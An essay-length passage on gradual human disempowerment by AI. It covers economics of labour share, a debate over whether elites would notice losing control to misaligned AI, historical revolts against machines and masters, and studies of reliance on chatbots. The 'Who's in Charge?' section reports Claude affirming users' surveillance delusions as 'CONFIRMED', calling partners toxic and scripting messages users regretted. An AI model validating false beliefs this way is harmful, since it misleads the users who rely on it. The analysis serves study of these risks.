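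In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs. AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, making food expensive while virtual entertainment stayed almost free. Huxley expected people who were content without freedom to want it back when rations fell, but by then they might be unable to regain it.

Recent work in economics makes relative disempowerment easier to imagine. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. No firm will pay a worker more than it would cost to have computers do the job. If replacing an accountant takes $60,000 of computing a year, her salary can't rise above $60,000.

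This does not make workers poorer on average. In the model, total wages are at least as high as before, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Restrepo notes that the argument weakens if such a zone would have to compete with the AI economy for scarce land or energy. Wages do, however, stop keeping pace with growth. If total wages stay at 60 while the economy grows from 100 to 10,000, labour's share falls from 60% to 0.6%, and most of the income goes to the owners of computers. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse. In the future he imagines, he writes, "we would not be missed", so a strike would have no force.

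Rising pay is a poor sign that people still have economic power, because pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximize wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied, so further automation should raise pay. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to a falling labour share. They also warn that such shifts are likely to cause serious social and political problems.

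If wages matter less, people's incomes will depend more on what they own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that human brains are distributed fairly evenly, whereas a small number of people own most capital and fewer still own AI services. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no stocks. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything, American incomes score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded stocks more than 0.9. Poorer households that do have wealth often hold much of it in an ordinary house, which would be of little use in a robot economy. Trammell and Patel expect that full automation would eventually send nearly all income to owners of capital,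 and that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks human labour might keep its share. In a 2026 conversation with Patel and Trammell, he argued that people will pay extra for some services because a human provides them. In one of his experiments, people offered much more for a one-off art print by a person than for one by an AI. When they heard there would be 500 copies, their offers for the human print dropped sharply, while their offers for the AI print did not change. This suggests that they had been paying for a connection with the artist. Trammell replied that a Mongolian long ago might have expected machines to make horses, yurts and yogurt so plentiful that people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people kept finding new things to buy, and singers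 still receive a tiny share of spending.

Imas also said that economists disagree about whether labour's share has fallen in recent decades, because accounting methods have changed. Even if he is right about the demand for human company, that demand would protect people's incomes better than it would protect their control. If everyone in a country worked as a nurse, host or musician, they might be paid well while machines still decided how the power stations ran.

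### Would people notice and stop it?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, doubts that these pressures would end in everyone losing power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that humans will still own the machines unless AI systems acquire property. These owners can ask AI advisers to invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax it heavily.

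Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose power while they had truthful, superhuman advisers to warn them. They would have strong reasons to cooperate and would deal with one another repeatedly, which can make cheating unprofitable. Suppose the ten firms face their choice every year, and all agree to delegate for ever if anyone cheats. A firm that cheats gains 2.5 in the first year and then loses 2 in every later year, so by the third year it is worse off than if it had kept its word. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are less hopeful about firms, because a rival can't easily see how much another company has automated, and automation is hard to undo.

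Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment require either misaligned AI, which does not faithfully pursue what people want, or power ending up with a small group of humans. He thinks a world in which everyone loses power even though engineers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is only mildly reassuring for most people, since they would be just as unable to overrule a few owners as to overrule a machine.

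He adds that people would have time to respond, because a gradual process gives more warning than a coup, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be wise anyway. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also includes his best attempt to argue the opposite. In this scenario, about 20 AI companies compete across several rival blocs, people adopt beliefs that justify whatever choices benefit them, and most prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them what they are losing. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely.

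Jan Kulveit and his co-authors David Krueger and David Duvenaud responded in the comments. Kulveit argued that owning shares protects people only if a state enforces their property rights. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. The answer was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments, they would all be in the pensioner's position.

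Another reply pointed out that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers. Trammell and Patel similarly note that new firms often grow fastest while they are still private, so people who can buy only publicly traded shares miss that growth. A commenter objected that legal limits on investing would keep out AI investors at least as much as human ones. If so, the limits would concentrate wealth among well-connected people without moving it to machines. Davidson suggests that governments could give everyone a sum from AI taxes, make them invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People's support would then not depend on a new decision every year, although they would still need a state that respected their accounts.

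Kulveit also doubted that formal power would continue to mean real power. The British king once had a large say in taxes and could spend the money, but now officials at His Majesty's Revenue and Customs merely collect it in his name. Citizens might own the AI economy, and politicians might sign its laws, with similarly little real power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar condition, in which people keep their formal authority after losing their effective influence, but cautions that dependence does not have to lead to it.

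Kulveit then asked whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the republic would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. They might do so if they still understood the systems well enough and could agree on the change, but a minister who relies on AI to explain the law may be unable to do either.

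The two sides came closest on cooperation among elites. One of the co-authors argued that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. Leaders who cared about the longer term would then have to make similar deals to avoid falling behind. Even if they all wanted to cooperate, they might fail to agree on how to divide the benefits. Aligned AI might also be slower or more expensive than the alternative, so competition could keep people from using it even after engineers learned to build it. Davidson accepted that competition might push people to hand power to misaligned AI, though he still thought they would have strong reasons to keep control. Part of the remaining disagreement was about whether to call this gradual disempowerment or a problem of misalignment.

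Everyone in this exchange assumed that AI would keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a financial crash or a political backlash could interrupt progress, and people have sometimes refused a technology outright.

People can refuse only what they notice, though, and they might not notice a loss of control from the usual economic figures. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and how complicated laws have become. These figures would show how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back. To test this, a government might require a bank or a ministry to run without AI for a week each year and publish what went wrong.

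### Did kings lose their power quietly?

A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that Kulveit had picked a bad example, because kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I of England defied Parliament and was executed, James II defied it and was deposed, and Louis XVI of France was guillotined. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the others. On this reading, AI would take over a few countries violently, and the rest would then surrender peacefully.

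British history contains both kinds of loss. The customs duties in Kulveit's example were among the things Charles I and Parliament quarrelled over before the civil war. But in 1760 George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands without a fight, in return for a fixed annual payment. The English landed aristocracy also lost much of its power to industrialists without a revolution. The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses that case, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, to argue that owning capital does not guarantee power during rapid technological change.

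The same reader suggested that persuasion also played a part. Most of the best writers were commoners, so aristocrats who wanted to read something witty often read arguments against aristocracy. AI systems that produced most of the culture might win people over in the same way. But the reader thought people would have an advantage that Louis XVI's court lacked. There was only one Voltaire, while a small share of the world's computing power might be enough to make arguments for human control as entertaining as those against it.

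The bloodshed suggests that people in power may notice they are losing it and fight back, as Davidson expects. But a king loses powers that belong to him personally, such as the right to levy a tax or dismiss a parliament. Each ordinary citizen has only a tiny share of control over the economy and the state, and may not notice losing it.

Charles I also depended on his subjects for taxes. He governed without Parliament for eleven years, but a war with the Scots left him short of money, and in 1640 he had to call it back. Its members could refuse him taxes until he dealt with their complaints. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would not have to call a parliament to raise money.

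## Does relying on AI already weaken judgement, skill and human ties?

Charles I's Parliament could bargain with him because its members knew what they wanted and could act together. People who rely on AI might lose some of that ability long before any government stops needing their taxes. They might accept a chatbot's answers about what is true and what to do, forget how to do the work it does for them, or come to prefer talking to it over talking to people. Researchers have looked for all three effects, but mostly over minutes or weeks rather than years.

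### A million and a half conversations

The largest study of how chatbots affect people's judgement is *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues published in January 2026. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest on several four-level scales from "none" to "severe". When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level, which is a fairly loose standard on such a short scale.

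The study defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This is very different from subordination, because even a prisoner can be empowered under this definition if she understands her position and acts on her own values within it.

Anthropic illustrates the three parts with someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might wrongly convince him that he is unsuited to other work, which would distort his view of reality. He might start to care more about pay and titles than about the creative work he really values. Or he might send a cover letter Claude wrote that leaves out his real reasons for wanting the new job. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead to each kind of distortion.

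| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user relies on Claude to say what is right and wrong | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many personal decisions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality.

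In some of the worst conversations, Claude told people who thought they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others it declared a user's partner toxic, or wrote a long series of romantic messages and said how many hours to wait before sending each one.

A few users treated Claude as a ruler. They called it "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and said it knew better than they did. The study rated about 1 in 3,900 conversations as severe cases of treating the AI as an authority, but some of these were roleplay. The rating model also mistakenly flagged conversations in which the user was the master and Claude the servant. Among the conversations it flagged as moderate or severe, Claude's most common role was expert or mentor, which is also how many people treat human professionals such as accountants.

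Some users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and later regretted it. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition. The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600 conversations, and signs that someone had adopted a false belief in about 1 in 2,100. Most of the people with false beliefs expressed no regret, because they still believed them.

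### Potential harm and a puzzling rise

These figures mostly measure the potential for harm, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. A woman who asks Claude to write an angry message to her sister may tone it down or never send it. If she sends it and regrets it a month later, she may not tell Claude. The ratings of potential harm could therefore overstate the actual harm, and the counts of regret probably understate it.

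The study also found that worrying conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not explain why. They based this finding on more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down. The increase was steepest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models, but it was too gradual for the release alone to explain. Personal topics had become more common, but the share of worrying conversations also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

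The share could even have risen without any change in how people used Claude for personal matters. Suppose users rate 100 conversations, of which 40 are complaints about useless answers and 5 are worrying. If the model improves and the complaints fall to 10, only 70 conversations are rated, and the 5 worrying ones make up 7% of them instead of 5%.

### Do people want to defer?

Users gave a thumbs up to the potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that ratings may capture what pleases people in the moment rather than what is good for them, or that they may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". These users asked Claude what to do and usually accepted the answer, and Anthropic stresses that Claude did not push them into anything.

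The restlessness argument relies on at least some people wanting to run their own lives, so a strong desire to defer to AI would weaken it. But a thumbs up is weak evidence of that desire. In many of the conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, the user brought the belief and Claude agreed with it. A man who enjoys hearing that he is right about his neighbours wants support for a judgement he made himself.

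Ratings also fell below average when a conversation showed signs that the user had already followed Claude's advice and acted against their own values. If people stop liking deference once they see the results, their desire to defer is not very robust. People also often defer to doctors and lawyers while keeping the power to dismiss them, and many participants in delegation experiments similarly preferred an adviser they could overrule. A better test would have people use a chatbot that makes their decisions for one month and a chatbot that first asks what matters to them for another, then let them choose which to keep.

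Even a passing taste for deference could matter if companies train their models to satisfy it. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program used in training to predict which answers people will like. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgement and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the preference model rated highest barely changed how common disempowering answers were. On this evidence, training with the preference model would neither encourage Claude to take over people's decisions nor discourage it from doing so.

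### Doctors who get used to help

Endoscopists use a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, which they then used only on some days. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

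Each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so losing a fifth of their detection rate in a few months would be remarkable. But the season or the mix of patients may have contributed to the drop, as the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, although the drop remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors found almost as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before, so they may have missed mainly less dangerous growths. However, advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate change.

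A larger trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. After they lost it, their share was 36.3%, not significantly different from where they had started.

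Timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the AI has gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have looked less carefully because they usually had AI to help, and might look carefully again if it were withdrawn. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since it had not helped them find more polyps. Their results are still compatible with a drop from about 28% to 23%, so the trial does not rule out some loss.

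### Programmers who never learn

Someone who uses AI from the start of learning a skill may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code package unfamiliar to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

Anthropic reported that programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67%. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and some of them spent much of their time working out what to ask the AI. The scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors as they worked and had to fix them.

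The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four programmers who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, nearly as high as those who worked alone. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more however they used it.

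In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers then gave stricter warnings, and about a quarter still used it. These were paid online workers who had good reason to finish quickly, but many employees do too. An employer who asks staff to practise without AI to preserve a skill may find that many of them don't.

### Fractions and giving up

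The strongest recent evidence comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They ran three randomized trials with 1,222 Americans. In the most careful one, participants first solved three easy fraction problems alone. They then did 11 more, most of them harder, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar preloaded with the answers. After that, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems. People who had used it solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. In a reading test with a similar design, the figures were 76% and 89%.

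An earlier fractions trial found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but the way it excluded participants probably exaggerated the difference. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, who could pass by copying its answers. More people who were bad at fractions therefore stayed in the AI group. The later trial fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI.

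Participants could also skip a problem without penalty. Those who had used AI skipped significantly more often in the first fractions trial and in the reading test, but in the more careful fractions trial the difference, 10% against 7%, could easily have been chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to instant answers, so working without help starts to feel like more effort. If AI does make people give up sooner, it could weaken the wish for challenge that is supposed to make them rebel.

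But skipping a fraction problem is a minor form of giving up when participants are paid the same either way. They had used the AI for only 10 to 15 minutes, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted until the next day. The people working alone had also just practised on 11 problems, so part of their advantage probably came from practice rather than from AI harming the others. In the more careful trial, participants who said they had used the AI for hints or explanations did about as well as those who had worked alone. The losses were concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers.

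*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 programmers who practised on the contest site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. Users whose practice records showed more signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of users linked to teams for two elite competitions. The paper's explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to practise better and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. If that is right, a society could use such tests to find and keep a skilled minority, even while most people let their skills decline. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and the researchers had to infer who was using AI.

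### Navigating by the stars

A person can lose a skill without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS. She still knows where she is and can go where she likes. On the paper's definition, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them.

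This is right, but it leaves out who runs the satellites. The United States government owns GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. A sailor who cannot find her position any other way is exposed to that power, so she may be dominated in the republican sense, even though her beliefs are true and she is sailing where she wants. The US Naval Academy had dropped celestial navigation from its courses but brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. The navy kept using GPS but wanted some officers who could navigate without it.

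To control a machine, people need to be able to notice its mistakes more than they need to be able to do its job. A manager who can't draw up accounts can still supervise an accountant if she can tell when the accounts look wrong. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group that used AI fell furthest behind the others at finding errors. If a programmer has a contractual right to reject any code an AI writes but can't tell good code from bad, she will either approve everything or reject code at random, and her right will give her very little control over the machine.

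### Company from a machine

People may also rely on chatbots for company. About 1 in 1,200 of the Claude conversations showed severe emotional attachment. Users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, but many treated it as a romantic partner. Some invented anniversaries and a shared past.

Talking to a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that it did so about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Their longest experiment lasted only a week.

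Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial in 2025 with 981 people. For four weeks, participants used ChatGPT by text or voice to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. Those who used it most each day tended to end up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

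Also in 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect in trials with more than 3,500 people. They altered an AI model to vary how strongly it encouraged users to form a relationship with it. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI company in future. Their psychological and social health did not noticeably improve.

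The novelty wore off, but people still wanted to come back. This counts against the expectation that boredom will free people from machines, and fits Orwell's comparison of machines to a habit-forming drug.

People also act on chatbots' personal advice. In another 2025 trial, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had British participants spend 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Three-quarters later said they had followed its advice. After two or three weeks, they were no happier than people who had only chatted with it casually. None of these trials shows that chatbots break up friendships or marriages, which would take longer to happen and to measure.

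### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users liked the older model's warm manner, and some described losing it as a bereavement. Others had built their work around it. Users protested on social media under the slogan #Keep4o, and within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for paying customers. He later admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake.

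In some ways, the protesters behaved as the restlessness argument predicts. When someone took away a choice they thought was theirs, they wanted it more, like the students whose promised record never arrived. They found one another, agreed on a target and quickly won a concession. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts about the campaign and found that being denied a choice helped turn private complaints into a collective demand for rights.

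But the protesters were fighting to keep something they depended on. OpenAI had offered them a newer model, and they wanted the old one back. They wanted a say, but mostly in which machine to rely on. If rebels ever tried to switch off a machine that people loved, campaigners like these might well defend it.

On balance, the episode counts slightly against the restlessness argument. It suggests that people will fight when somebody takes away what they are used to, such as a freedom or a companion. A machine government that kept supplying the things people loved might therefore have their support. The protesters also had a sudden loss to react to and a company to blame, and people who lost control gradually might have neither.

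Their success also depended on OpenAI wanting their subscriptions. In February 2026 the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested, but this time OpenAI did not bring it back.

### From individuals to whole societies

One step of the dependence argument is that people who hand a task to machines may become less able or less willing to take it back. The experiments on individuals make this plausible for some tasks and some ways of using AI. They do not show that a whole society has become, or is becoming, unable to govern itself without machines.

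AI's effects on skill are hard to measure. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can test what people learn, but only in small groups. AI companies have usage records on a huge scale, but these do not show what users could do without AI. The paper states that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

Better measurements of individuals would not be enough to show whether a society had lost an ability or control over its decisions. A society can keep an ability that most of its members lack. Few people know how to make penicillin, but a country needs only enough people who do. A society could also lose control while its members kept all their skills and judgement, if competition pushed firms and governments to hand decisions to AI. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that people could lose influence over the economy and the state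 whether or not they experience the personal disempowerment it measures.

An individual weakness is more dangerous to a society when everyone shares it. Suppose a million voters each ask a friend to explain a complicated tax proposal. Many of the friends will get it wrong, but some will make it sound better than it is and others worse, so their mistakes will partly cancel out. If all million voters ask the same chatbot and it gives them the same wrong explanation, they will all be wrong in the same direction. Measuring how often individual conversations contain errors would not distinguish between these two cases.

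It also matters whose skills decline. A million people forgetting how to add fractions may do less harm than the only two hundred engineers who can restart a country's power grid by hand forgetting how, because the whole country would then depend on machines to do it. A survey of ordinary users would probably not include any of those engineers.

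## When have people refused a technology or thrown off a master?

People have often tried to give up a machine or get rid of a master, and they have occasionally succeeded. Their anger explains the results less well than three other factors: their leverage (what they could withhold or destroy), whether a rival could gain by ignoring the refusal, and whether they had a tolerable substitute for what they refused. For example, a country with engineers who can still restart its power grid by hand could do without the machines that normally do the job.

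### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began in the Midlands, where knitters made their living on the knitting frame, a machine more than two hundred years old. They objected to low pay, shoddy goods and employers who hired people without an apprenticeship. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, workers had few legal ways to bargain because Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799 and repealed many old laws on wages. In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm argued that the Midlands Luddites smashed frames to force concessions from their employers, and disputed the common belief that this never worked.

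Frame-breaking worked for a while. The frames stood in workshops and cottages all over the countryside, where soldiers could not guard them. E. P. Thompson wrote in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that by early 1812 most Midlands employers had agreed to pay better prices and wages had risen by as much as two shillings a week. But the knitters failed to get a law protecting their trade, and frame-breaking returned in 1814 and 1816.

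The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, had a harder fight, because the new shearing frame could replace them altogether. A pay rise would not have saved them, because rivals with frames would have undersold any mill owner who kept paying croppers. According to National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, the government sent an estimated 12,000 troops to the Luddite districts, employed thousands of informers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 a commission in York sentenced 17 Luddites to hang. By Thompson's figures, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817.

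### Captain Swing

Farm labourers had more success against the threshing machine. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husk, had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to break the machines. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking followed across 45 counties, along with threatening letters signed "Captain Swing".

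In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the Swing riots. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes known to have the machines and in 13.6% of the others. That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, though they had been no calmer than other parishes before 1830.

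By this method, each extra machine led to more than six extra riots, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3 riots. The estimate is probably too high because the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements for the machines mention only 36 of them. If the records include about one machine in nine, the true effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

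The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those closer to them, where a labourer who lost his winter work could more easily leave. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive. The results are consistent with people rioting when they lost their living to a machine and had nowhere else to go. This weakens any version of the restlessness argument that relies on boredom, and suggests that a government could prevent much of the anger by replacing the lost wages.

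The army put down the riots. The courts passed 252 death sentences, but only 19 people were hanged. Nearly 500 were transported to Australia. Even so, Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that this was the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because farmers were slow to bring the machines back. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* likewise reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas, but the published article omits this claim.

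Giving way did the farmers little harm. They still had flails and plenty of cheap labour, and when they laid off threshers, they had to help support these workers through the local tax for poor relief. Some farmers were glad to see the machines go. Economic historians have linked the riots to the Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote, but most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884, by which time steam threshers were common.

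### Judging machines one at a time

The Amish, a Christian group of more than 400,000 people in North America, have refused many machines for over a century without destroying other people's. They accept some machines, but first consider how each would affect the community. Each church district, usually a few dozen households, agrees on its own rules.

Around 1910 the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from their homes, partly because calls encouraged gossip and replaced visits. Later they allowed shared telephones in small sheds outside. Many Amish will ride in a car but not own one, since a family with a car could easily lose touch with its neighbours. In some districts a farmer may use a tractor engine to drive machinery at the barn but must work the fields with horses.

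An Amish church member who buys a car despite the ban risks being excluded from the church and avoided by friends and relatives, and so stands to lose more than they gain. About 85% of Amish children nevertheless choose to join the church as adults. Competition from outside has been harder to resist. Farmers with tractors can work far more land, and most Amish families no longer live mainly by farming. Many run workshops and sell furniture or sheds to their non-Amish neighbours. The Amish also rely on outside hospitals and on a state that defends them, so it is doubtful whether a whole country could live this way among hostile rivals.

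The Amish method avoids one problem with gradual loss of control. People who accept one convenience after another may never decide how much control they are willing to give up overall. The Amish consider that question each time they decide whether to accept a new convenience.

### Two modern refusals

Some countries have turned down a technology that worked. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in November 1978 its voters decided by 50.5% to 49.5% never to switch it on. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 after decades of protest.

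Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that closing reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 cost Germany between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. But Germany still had enough electricity, since coal, gas, wind and imports were all available, and neighbouring countries that kept their reactors did not gain decisive power over it. A decision to give up nuclear power could also be reversed. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to phase it out and repealed the plan in 2025.

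The refusal to clone human beings has held more firmly. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced a verified human clone since. Countries gave up little by refusing. Cloning animals often produced dead or sick offspring, most infertile couples had other ways to have a child, and allowing human cloning would not have made a country richer or helped it win a war. The restraint has held without a law in every country, as the United States still has no federal ban.

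AI differs from cloning on almost all of these points. A company that uses AI well may cut its costs this year, and an army that uses it well may beat one that does not. Refusing AI would be more like giving up electricity than giving up one way of generating it.

### Why slavery lasted

Discontent is not enough to end subordination. Slavery lasted in the Americas from the early sixteenth century until Brazil abolished it in 1888, even though enslaved people resisted throughout. The historian David Richardson estimated that captives revolted on perhaps one slave voyage in ten. On land, enslaved people ran away, formed free settlements in forests and mountains, and sometimes took up arms.

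Most resistance was quieter than open revolt. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), based on two years in a Malaysian rice village, the political scientist James C. Scott described how poor villagers worked slowly on purpose, stole grain, pretended not to understand and spread gossip about the rich. He argued that peasants and slaves have generally relied on tactics like these because open revolt is so often suicidal. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he added that powerless people learn to act content in front of the powerful and say what they think only among themselves. Slaves' bowing to their master was therefore better evidence that they feared punishment than that they accepted his rule.

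These tactics worked because masters needed the labour. A slave who worked slowly or hid in the woods for a fortnight at harvest time cost her owner money, and killing her would have cost him more. Owners therefore made concessions. In the rice fields of South Carolina, many slaves had a set daily task and could tend their own gardens once they finished it. Such concessions made life more bearable but left the owners in charge. They may even have helped slavery to last, by giving slaves something to lose.

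Slave owners needed labour more than they needed any particular labourer. Sugar planters worked people to death and bought replacements. By 1791 traders had landed more than 700,000 Africans in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, but only about 500,000 enslaved people were living there.

Revolt was far more dangerous than working slowly. Masters had guns, patrols and informers, and neighbouring owners helped one another. In 1831 Nat Turner and his followers killed about 55 white people in Virginia. White mobs and militias killed scores of black people in revenge, many of whom had taken no part in the revolt, and the state tightened its slave laws. That Christmas as many as 60,000 enslaved Jamaicans stopped work or joined a rebellion. They killed 14 white people, and the authorities killed more than 500 rebels. The rising failed but alarmed the British government, and in 1833 Parliament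 voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire, with £20 million in compensation for the owners and nothing for the slaves.

In the late 1970s, combine harvesters took away much of the harvest work that poor families in Scott's village relied on. Some women hinted that they would not plant rice for farmers who hired the combines, but backed down when the farmers threatened to bring in planters from elsewhere. Somebody put sand in the fuel tanks of a few machines at night, but the combines stayed in use.

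### The revolt that founded a state

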